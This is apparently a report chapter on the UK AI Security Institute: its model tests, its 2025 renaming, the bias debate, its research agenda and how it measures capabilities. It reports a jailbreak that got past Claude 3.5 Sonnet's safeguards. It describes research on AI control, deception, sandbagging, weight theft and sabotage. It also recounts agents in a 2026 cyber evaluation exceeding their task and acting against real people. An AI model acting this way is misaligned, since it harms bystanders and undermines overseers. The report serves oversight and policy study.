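The published findings mainly compare each model with earlier ones, and sometimes with human experts. These comparisons show whether a new model adds to what is already available, but not whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold. They were also rough. In November the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level cyber challenges within ten attempts, and in December the same model scored 46%. Those figures are consistent with 5 of 14 challenges and 6 of 13, so the ten-point difference may reflect only one extra success and a slightly different set of tasks.

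The technical report's summary gives 46% for o1 at the same level, while its detailed results give 36%. The lower figure is probably right, because NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also uses it.

As in May, the safeguards results were clearer. The institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a jailbreak it had developed for the previous version, without changing it. The model complied with 78% of a set of harmful questions on a single attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts.

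The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before each model's release. The Claude results became public four weeks after launch, and the o1 results 13 days after. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety document for o1 but did not include the results.

The capability scores are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

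## The change of name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, eight weeks after the o1 report, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. People who work on AI risk usually use "safety" for a wide range of harms, including accidents and systems that escape human control, and "security" for protection against attackers. But the terms overlap, and the founding paper had included both in the institute's scope, so the new name alone did not determine what the institute would test.

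### The announcement

In its press release, DSIT said the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute would set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that reports of AI-generated abuse material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images.

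DSIT also promised closer work with defence and security bodies. The institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

In the most disputed sentence of the press release, DSIT wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on understanding the most serious risks.

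On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services and scientific research. The new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, was responsible for it. But DSIT put the agreement in the same press release as the name change, so Anthropic appeared both as a partner in the government's plans for growth and as a company whose models the institute tested.

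### How ministers described the change

Ten days later Kyle explained the decision twice more, though the wording varied. He wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees his department (Kyle, 2025), and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025).

| Text | On bias and free speech | On whether the work was changing |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | The work "won't change", but there is a "renewed focus" |
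| Speech, 14 February | Staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | The name matches what most people would expect such an institute to do |
| Letter, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on" such issues | The name "better reflects" the institute's focus and meets public expectations |
| Written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias | The name reflects priorities the team "have always focussed on" |

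"Will not focus" sounds like a decision about the institute's future work, while "doesn't centre on" describes its existing work. Kyle used the first phrase in the letter and the second in the statement on the same day, so he probably saw no conflict between them. Both could be true if bias had been a minor subject and the institute was now dropping it. But none of the four texts makes clear whether researchers at the institute could go ahead with any bias tests they had planned for that spring.

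Deciding what counts as bias is also different from testing for it. In the career advice experiment that AISI published in 2024, researchers measured whether a model recommended different jobs to teenagers with richer and poorer parents. They could report the difference and let politicians decide whether it was unfair. Kyle's speech and written statement therefore leave room for such tests. The press release and the letter leave less room, although the phrase "not focus on" does not rule them out.

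A DSIT spokesperson went further than any of these texts, saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

### Models from anywhere, and risks from the models themselves

Kyle told the conference that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. He repeated the instruction in the letter and the written statement, but DSIT left it out of the press release.

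In the speech, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, then said that the institute needed to examine models from every jurisdiction. He had earlier cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI can advance. Chinese models are the most obvious explanation for the instruction, though he did not give them as the reason.

The instruction gave the institute no new powers. Its staff can download and test an open model without permission, but they still depend on companies for deeper access to closed ones. Kyle also stressed that the testing was not "a barrier to market access". He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with its allies.

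All of the texts except the press release also discuss risks from the models themselves. In the speech, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He added that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work.

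Kyle was more restrained with Parliament. In the letter, he cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them. He used almost the same words in the written statement. He did not mention artificial general intelligence or catastrophe in either text.

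Work on autonomous systems remained part of the institute's official remit after the change of name. In October 2025 a government minister listed it alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Anyone who read only the press release could easily have concluded that the institute was giving up this work, and the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) gives the same impression. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would "now be dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats", which is too narrow even as a summary of the press release.

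### What had already changed

Earlier documents contradict the spokesperson's claim that bias had never been a priority. When the government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, it said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also mentions tools for checking training data for bias. DSIT's founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities".

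The claim is right about freedom of speech, which was not on that list. DSIT said the institute would not focus on it, but the institute had never announced that it would. Critics often accuse work on disinformation of threatening free speech, so the department may have been thinking of disinformation, a priority that AISI had already dropped.

The institute moved away from bias more gradually. In February 2024 AISI still reported experiments on bias but left it out of its definition of societal impacts, as it did again in October. AISI gave two examples of what the area covered: whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs, and whether its advice is "safe and beneficial". Biased career advice could arguably fall under the second, but the institute did not say so.

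The move away from bias therefore began under the Conservative government that founded the institute, and a Labour minister later made it explicit. Even in 2023 the government had been inconsistent about bias. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, a paper setting out the scope of the Bletchley summit, suggested that existing work elsewhere was the best way to deal with misinformation, bias and discrimination. That decision concerned the agenda of a two-day meeting, but the argument was much the same as Kyle's in 2025.

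The institute was also interested in crime before its name changed. Its societal impacts team was considering criminal misuse by October 2024. With the new name, the institute announced a team dedicated to the subject and a partnership with the Home Office.

It is less clear whether the partnership with Dstl was new. DSIT wrote in the press release that the institute "will" partner with Dstl. But Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would "continue" to work closely with others in government, and described its collaboration with Dstl in the present tense. The institute and Dstl may already have been working together before the announcement.

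| Subject | Before February 2025 | New in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Priorities from November 2023 | More emphasis on defence and security partners |
| Bias | A priority in November 2023, a case study in February 2024, absent from the October 2024 description | A public statement that the institute would not focus on it |
| Criminal misuse | Cyber-crime named in November 2023, criminal misuse in general by October 2024 | A dedicated team, the Home Office partnership, and child sexual abuse images as a named subject |
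| Open models | In scope from November 2023 | An explicit instruction to test models from any country |
| Loss of control | A priority throughout, later under the heading of autonomous systems | No change of subject |

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is a fair description of most of the institute's published work, whose main test results were about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but it is wrong as a description of everything the institute set out to do.

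These documents record what the institute and the government said, which may differ from what staff did. AISI might have kept testing for bias after October 2024 without publishing anything, or stopped months earlier.

The institute had already moved away from bias before February 2025, but the statement about bias made it harder to return to the subject. A member of staff who proposed a large study of bias would now have had to explain why it was compatible with the minister's public position.

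### Critics who wanted bias kept in scope

The Ada Lovelace Institute was among the first to object. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms "if not in AISI".

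Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the decision a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms. The press release does not mention training data, but Dudfield had some grounds for his concern because the government had suggested in 2023 that the institute might develop tools to examine training data.

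The government replied that other programmes dealt with bias. In his letter, Kyle cited a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy). According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the competition awarded more than £465,000 to four projects. That is less than 1% of the institute's later annual funding. The competition ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle's letter.

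The projects produced useful evidence. Coefficient Systems, a British company, gave nine language models near-identical CVs under names associated with four ethnic groups and asked the models to rank the CVs. The models showed racial and gender bias, which varied with the job. One tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post. Researchers at King's College London found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital was less accurate for patients with short medical records, including younger patients with few other illnesses. The other two projects examined software that predicts university students' performance and a model that analyses financial text.

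But the four grants were no substitute for a permanent testing body, because none gave the government a continuing way to test each new frontier model for bias before release. Three of the projects studied systems built for a particular purpose, and only the CV project compared a range of language models. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute itself had argued that safety depends on the product and its setting, and these projects tested AI in the kinds of settings where bias affects people.

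In July 2025 a junior minister, answering a question about gender bias, said that the competition had "recently concluded" and described it as part of the government's work on AI assurance (Clark, 2025). A later answer relied more on existing law and regulators, including data protection and equality legislation, and said that the institute's work "complemented" these efforts (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). However, the work it described was testing models' safeguards with companies, which does not test for bias.

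### Other objections and qualified support

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, focused less on bias than on the partnership with Dstl. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the military use of frontier models. She argued that such models can be hacked and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She worried that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would make these systems look ready when they were not. She wanted evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships, which is difficult for an institute that needs companies' consent to test unreleased models.

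The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the government had changed too little. Its head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she said the new name "achieves little" because the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks. Her view supports the government's claim of continuity, and as a critic she had no reason to defend the decision.

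Public support came mostly from people with a stake in the announcement. Hogarth called the new team and partnerships "the next stage" of the institute's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would continue to work closely with the institute, in the same press release that announced the company's agreement with the government. Brad Carson, president of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more guarded. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

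Criticism continued in Parliament into March 2026, when the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell said that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from "safety" to "growth", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). The emphasis did shift, since the press release has "unleash growth" in its title. But the reasoning behind it dated from at least 2023, when DSIT argued that making AI safer would encourage people to adopt it.

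### The American explanation

Several commentators connected the new name with the United States. Three days before the Munich announcement, the UK and the US had declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticised AI safety efforts. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle presented the new name as a further move away from safety after Paris. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, went further and described the UK as aligning itself with new American priorities.

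The dates support only part of this explanation. AISI had already shifted its focus from bias to criminal misuse before Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, so American policy after the election cannot have caused that shift. Britain was not copying an American name either, because the US did not rename its own institute until June 2025.

American politics could still have influenced when the government announced the new name and how it explained the change. That might account for the reference to freedom of speech, which had not appeared among the institute's evaluation priorities. But Kyle gave no such reason in the speech, the letter or the written statement, and the case for American influence rests mainly on timing.

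## The May 2025 research agenda and how it groups the problems

On 6 May 2025, less than three months after it was renamed, AISI published a research agenda covering eleven fields of work. techUK (2024) had pointed out that companies could use the institute's earlier statement to see which risks it was prioritising. AISI also wanted to use the agenda to hire researchers, find collaborators and encourage others to fund and study the same problems. It may therefore have written most about problems outsiders could help with, which were not necessarily the ones it spent most on.

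AISI divided its work into research on risks and research on solutions. Six of the eight risk headings each cover one kind of harm, and the other two cover testing methods that apply to all six.

| Part of the agenda | Heading | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risks: domains | Cyber misuse | AI that supports or carries out malicious activity against computer systems |
| | Dual-use science | AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks, and its misuse |
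| | Criminal misuse | AI that supports a range of crimes |
| | Autonomous systems | AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight |
| | Societal resilience | Risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society |
| | Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades, deceives or imperceptibly influences people |
| Risks: general methods | Science of evaluations | Accurate and robust measurement |
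| | Capabilities post-training | Capability elicitation |
| Solutions | Safeguard analysis | Measures against people who misuse or attack AI systems |
| | Control | Restrictions on systems that might try to evade them |
| | Alignment | Systems' own goals and honesty |

The headings overlap, and they reflect how AISI organised its staff more closely than they reflect the divisions between risks. The cyber, criminal misuse and autonomous systems teams also planned work on mitigations, and the solutions teams run their own evaluations. AISI listed a study of whether chatbots can deceive people under the heading "human influence", but described the behaviour it measures as a critical link in the chain leading to loss of control.

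AISI withheld the details of its work on dual-use science, but other entries in the agenda mention it. The post-training team counted it among the domains where better elicitation mattered most, and the safeguards team worked with the dual-use science researchers to identify how attackers might misuse a model. "Science" could cover more than the chemical and biological capabilities that AISI named in February 2024, but AISI still wrote of "chemical-biological risks" in the agenda's introduction. The new heading alone therefore does not show that the work had widened.

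### How AISI chose the problems

AISI said that, when setting priorities, it looked for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse. It also favoured solutions that a government-backed research body was best placed to deliver. AISI had already emphasised advanced AI in October 2024, when it explained that in its first year it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models.

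AISI did not rank the six domains or say how it weighed these factors. The closest it came to a ranking was one sentence that gave cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems as examples of the most serious emerging risks. That sentence omits societal resilience and human influence, which is a slight sign that they mattered less to AISI.

The factors help explain why the agenda does not mention bias. A biased recruitment model used by thousands of employers would do widespread harm, but far less advanced systems have the same fault, and bodies outside government can test for it. AISI did not make this argument, which would be hard to apply consistently. Under societal resilience, AISI listed threats to economic stability from labour market changes, which universities and other government departments can also study. It also listed harm to people's health from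 unreliable AI outputs, a risk that does not depend on the most advanced models.

The institute planned to influence events by three routes:

- **State awareness.** It would share findings with decision-makers, mainly in the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security bodies, so that they could choose well-targeted policies.
- **International protocols.** It would turn research findings into best practices and standards, and persuade developers and other countries to adopt them.
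- **Independent technical partner.** It would test the most advanced models, tell developers about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and recommend improvements.

Each route depends on someone else acting on the institute's advice, as had been the case since 2023. AISI did not name the public as an audience for any of these routes, so it could do well by its own measure while publishing very little, which could make the programme harder for outsiders to judge.

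### From four areas to eleven headings

The table compares the February 2024 document with the agenda. Some rows come from AISI's list of research topics outside its four testing areas.

| February 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: chemical and biological capabilities | Dual-use science | Split from cyber |
| Misuse: cyber offence | Cyber misuse | Split from chemistry and biology |
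| Not named as a general subject | Criminal misuse | Added |
| Societal impacts: how interacting with AI affects people | Human influence | Split |
| Societal impacts: which tasks people use AI for | Societal resilience | Split and widened |
| Autonomous systems: self-copying | Autonomous systems | Kept |
| Autonomous systems: deceiving people | Autonomous systems and human influence | Split |
| Autonomous systems: persuading people | Human influence | Moved |
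| Autonomous systems: building more capable AI | None | No longer named as an evaluation target |
| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis, under solutions | Moved |
| Research topics: elicitation and alignment | Capabilities post-training; alignment | Moved to headings of their own |
| Not named | Science of evaluations; control | Added |

Most of the changes seem to result from the institute's growth. When it had about two dozen researchers, it put several subjects under each heading, and as it grew it could separate them. In its review of 2025, AISI said it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". That focus is hard to see in this list, which is longer and broader than the old one, although the institute had by then stopped researching bias.

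Societal resilience, like criminal misuse, was an addition with earlier roots. AISI called it "a new research activity for 2025", but had opened grants for "systemic" AI safety, a closely related subject, in October 2024 and announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

Child sexual abuse images had a less certain place in the agenda. DSIT's February press release had presented them as a subject for the new criminal misuse team, but in May AISI listed them separately, as an "emerging area" in which it was exploring how to help. DSIT seems to have announced the work before it was established in AISI's research programme. AISI published its approach to the subject that December.

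The May 2025 agenda brought back two concerns from the founding paper that had disappeared in February 2024, poorly protected model weights and AI that adapts to human intervention. AISI planned to test whether an AI system could steal weights from its developer and whether it could get around the measures meant to control it. The return of these concerns is a reason not to assume that AISI permanently dropped the one evaluation target that disappeared in 2025.

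That target was AI that speeds up AI development, which the institute had already examined in 2024. It paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to interview AI researchers about how far AI might automate their work and how to test for the relevant abilities. It also included AI development tasks in its published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

In the agenda, AISI still expected AI systems to do research inside the companies that build them, but it now asked whether people could trust that research, for example whether a system might sabotage work on safety. It did not list how much AI could accelerate development as something to measure.

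UK AISI nevertheless continued the testing. Seven months later, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* listed simplified AI research and development among the institute's tests of autonomy, and defined the risk as AI "dramatically increasing the rate of AI development". AISI has not explained the omission, but secrecy is an unlikely reason because the institute later published some of the results.

### The move towards mitigations

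AISI had explained its new emphasis on solutions eight weeks before the agenda, in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published on 11 March 2025. It argued that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the means of making it safe, and that the gap "is growing fast". The institute had spent the previous year building evaluations and would now expand its work on reducing the risks they revealed. It was hiring for all three solutions teams and had set up a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profits.

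The post does not measure the gap, which would be difficult to do because capabilities and mitigations have no common scale. In December, UK AISI reported that some companies' safeguards had improved considerably, but that it had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

AISI gave each solutions team a different part of the problem. The safeguards team deals with people who misuse AI systems or attack them. Control research aims to prevent serious harm even when an AI system is trying to get around its restrictions. Alignment research aims to build systems that follow human intentions and so do not attempt such harm. AISI wanted both control and alignment research because it expected control methods to become unreliable once systems were capable enough.

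This expansion made practical sense. An institute that finds a dangerous capability but knows no way to reduce the danger can offer a government little beyond delay, and AISI had no power to delay anything. Mitigation research lets it give developers advice they can use, which they are more likely to accept.

The expansion also created a potential conflict of interest. If the institute helps a company design a safeguard and later tests that safeguard, it is partly testing its own advice. The agenda includes a limited internal check, in which the science of evaluations team would question the claims and methods AISI used in testing. But that team is part of the same institute, and it mainly studies how to measure capabilities rather than the quality of safeguards.

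The move towards mitigations began before the institute changed its name. DSIT assigned it basic safety research in 2023, and AISI listed alignment as a research topic in February 2024. In August 2024 it announced work on safety cases for future models, focusing on loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The main change in 2025 was the scale of the work. By February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project had funded 60 projects, and new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million.

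Three of the eleven headings (autonomous systems, control and alignment) deal mainly with AI systems that act against human intentions, so loss of control remained a large part of the programme after the institute changed its name.

### An outside ranking

AISI did not publish any comparison between its chosen problems and those it rejected. An independent survey that appeared in the same month offers a partial check. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 researchers from universities, companies and civil society to rate areas of technical research from a list of 105. Respondents used two five-point scales and rated only the areas they knew:

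- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25. These were the top five:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score | Closest heading in the agenda |
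|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge and change as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | Science of evaluations |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Dual-use science |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | Autonomous systems; human influence |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | Control |
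| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Cyber misuse |

AISI's agenda had a heading for each of these areas, although it did not mention radiological or nuclear risks. The respondents had all answered by 4 March, two months before the agenda appeared, so they were not simply endorsing it.

But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers invited 515 people, and about one in ten took part. The participants made 546 assessments, about five per area, but four of the top five areas had only three or four raters on each scale. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to about 19.8, putting it third. O'Brien and colleagues described the results as "directional".

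The definition of importance also resembles AISI's interest in severe and widespread harm, so some agreement was likely. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it. Their ranking therefore cannot show whether AISI was right to include societal resilience or to leave out bias.

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical work generally scored above theory. These results support AISI's original work on testing more than its growing interest in alignment, where its initial plans relied heavily on mathematical theory. However, the scoring penalised work needing more than two years or $10 million. AISI could reasonably take on slower problems because it had government funding and expected to last longer than a typical grant.

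The survey also identified eight areas that respondents considered highly important but too difficult to advance at that scale. Some involved security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain and controlling access to models, and others involved understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues thought both would probably need large programmes lasting several years, which seem suited to a government-backed body. AISI gave neither its own heading. It planned for several teams to use techniques for examining a model's internal workings. It also planned to test whether AI systems could break into a developer's infrastructure, though such tests would not in themselves secure it.

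### Which priorities produced public results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows which parts of the agenda had produced results that UK AISI was willing to publish. It covers six domains: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy skills, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. UK AISI presented the report as a resource for governments, companies and the public. The agenda's three routes to impact had not included the public as an audience.

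One of the longest discussions covered chemistry and biology, which AISI had declined to describe in May. The institute still withheld details of its most sensitive tests, but it now disclosed which broad abilities it measured.

Research on human influence also produced substantial results, on political persuasion and emotional dependence. Research on societal resilience produced less. UK AISI reported on the use of AI agents in finance, but limited its discussion of society to effects "closely coupled with capability progress", which excluded broader economic change. The agenda had listed the labour market, and UK AISI published a pilot study of workers' productivity in February 2026. The two general teams appear mainly in a supporting role, through experiments with better scaffolds and checks on automated grading.

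Criminal misuse, control and alignment had no sections of their own, which is unsurprising in a report about trends. Showing a trend requires repeated measurements, and the government had announced the criminal misuse team only ten months earlier. Control and alignment research often produces methods rather than scores that can be compared across models.

AISI published work on all three elsewhere. It released a software library for control experiments in October 2025, and in November it described tests of Anthropic's models for misalignment. Early in 2026 it published a method for measuring how much AI could help with fraud and cybercrime. Every heading in the agenda had led to some public output within a year, although a published method is much weaker evidence of progress than test results.

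### After the agenda

AISI had not replaced the agenda by mid-November 2026, when its blog listed no later version and no second trends report. At the end of that month, the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still linked to the agenda.

The institute's organisation seems to have changed since the agenda was published. It now files posts about jailbreaks, tests for misalignment and attacks on companies' internal monitoring under "Red Team", whereas the agenda divided that work among several teams. A newer label, "Model Transparency", covers a May 2026 report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. The agenda's eleven headings therefore reflect the institute's structure in 2025 better than its current one.

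The closest thing to an update to the agenda is AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. It followed a speech on 22 September in which the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for secure and transparent AI development. AISI argued that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices companies used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself".

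This shifts the emphasis from testing models to advising companies on how to build them. Pre-deployment testing protects the public from a dangerous release, but it may come too late if a system can cause harm during training or internal use. The agenda had already covered this danger as a research problem, mainly under the heading of control. In October 2026 AISI set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed, which it hoped would later inform formal technical standards. It said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

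The institute had recently faced the same problem in its own work. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed evaluations. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

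In May 2025, AISI planned to make its cyber tests more realistic, but its research agenda had no heading for the risks of running them. A more realistic test gives better information about what an attacker could do, but it also gives a capable agent more opportunities to do harm.

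## Capability elicitation and the science of measurement

A model may score low in an evaluation because it lacks an ability, because the testers failed to bring it out, or by chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. AISI's work on elicitation deals with the testers' failures, and its work on measurement deals largely with chance. Repeating a test makes the score more precise, but if the prompt is bad, the score will still be too low.

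### From a research topic to a team

In February 2024 AISI listed elicitation only as a research topic. By October it was using five elicitation methods in its evaluations, but it said that how much of a system's ability they could bring out was an "open scientific question". It said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

AISI's May 2025 agenda covered elicitation under its own heading, "Capabilities Post Training". AISI warned there that without better elicitation, policymakers could underestimate what the best models can do and how soon those abilities might become widely accessible. The team built its own agents, developed specialist tools, such as those for analysing compiled programs, and trained models further.

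AISI reported that its agent had the best result on Cybench, a public set of cyber challenges, and came third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. A year earlier, its scaffold had trailed the best system on the GAIA benchmark by seven points. Because the benchmarks differ, these results don't show how much the scaffold improved, but by 2025 AISI's agents were at least competitive with the best public ones.

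### Five ways to raise a score

| Method | What the testers change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions, examples or documents they give the model | Asking for a plan before the answer, or including solved examples |
| Parameter settings | The settings that control how the model produces text | Lowering the "temperature", which makes answers more predictable |
| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through further training | Training on questions and answers about chemistry |
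| Scaffolding | The software around the model | Adding a command line, or feeding each result back to the model |
| Removing safeguards | The measures that stop the model from helping | Using a jailbreak, or a version without refusal training |

Prompting takes the fewest resources of these methods and can have large effects. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites experiments in which subtle changes to a prompt's format moved the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 percentage points, though that is an extreme case. It also cites Anthropic's finding that changes such as replacing "(A)" with "(1)" can shift accuracy by about five points, which could be enough to change whether a model appears to beat its predecessor.

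The best prompt and settings also depend on the model. In a September 2024 post, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen described how AISI tuned its approach for each model separately. Some models responded particularly well to solved examples, while others were sensitive to temperature.

Fine-tuning a closed model usually requires the developer's cooperation. This is one reason AISI planned more elicitation work on open models, which users can customise far more.

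Unlike the other methods, removing safeguards reveals an ability that the model already has but withholds. As a partial check for when testers cannot remove them, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggested reporting correct answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of those the model attempted. If a model attempts 70 of 100 questions and gets 49 right, the two scores are 49% and 70%. The higher score is a better guide to ability if refusals are spread evenly across easy and hard questions, but it is too generous if the model mostly refuses the hardest ones.

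All five methods assume that the model is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which AISI studied under the heading of autonomous systems.

### Paying outsiders for scaffolds and tests

A tester with only one scaffold can easily mistake the scaffold's faults for the model's. In November 2024 AISI offered, through a bounty programme, to buy or license scaffolds that improved agents' planning, coding and ability to carry out tasks. The programme also paid for new tests of autonomous systems, such as tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet.

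Applicants first submitted a design. Those who went on to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs, and AISI expected to pay £100–£200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000–£15,000 in total. At those rates, a £15,000 task takes 75 to 150 hours to develop, which helps explain why testers have so few good agent tasks.

AISI extended the deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected. The programme's results are less clear. AISI's blog had listed no post about the winners by late October 2026.

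### Keeping practice questions out of the test

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. Putting the answers in the prompt, for example, would produce a perfect score without showing how the model would handle a new question. A milder version of this happens by accident when staff tune a prompt on the same questions they use for the final score.

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the prompt. If staff try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and keep the one that scores highest, its score will average about 63%. On 50 new questions, the same prompt will average 50%, because the extra 13 points came from choosing the luckiest of the 20 results.

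AISI avoided this by dividing its questions into three sets. Staff took the solved examples for their prompts from a training set, compared elicitation techniques on a validation set, and used a test set only for the final score. The split works only if staff do not revise the prompts after seeing the final score. It also leaves fewer questions for each purpose, so the result of a small private test can be trustworthy but imprecise.

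### Averages and best attempts

The score also depends on how many attempts the testers allow and how they combine the results. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a task 10% of the time therefore has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
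|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

The single-attempt score and the best-of-ten score are both valid. The single-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance or cannot recognise a good answer. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so the best-of-ten score is a better guide to that threat.

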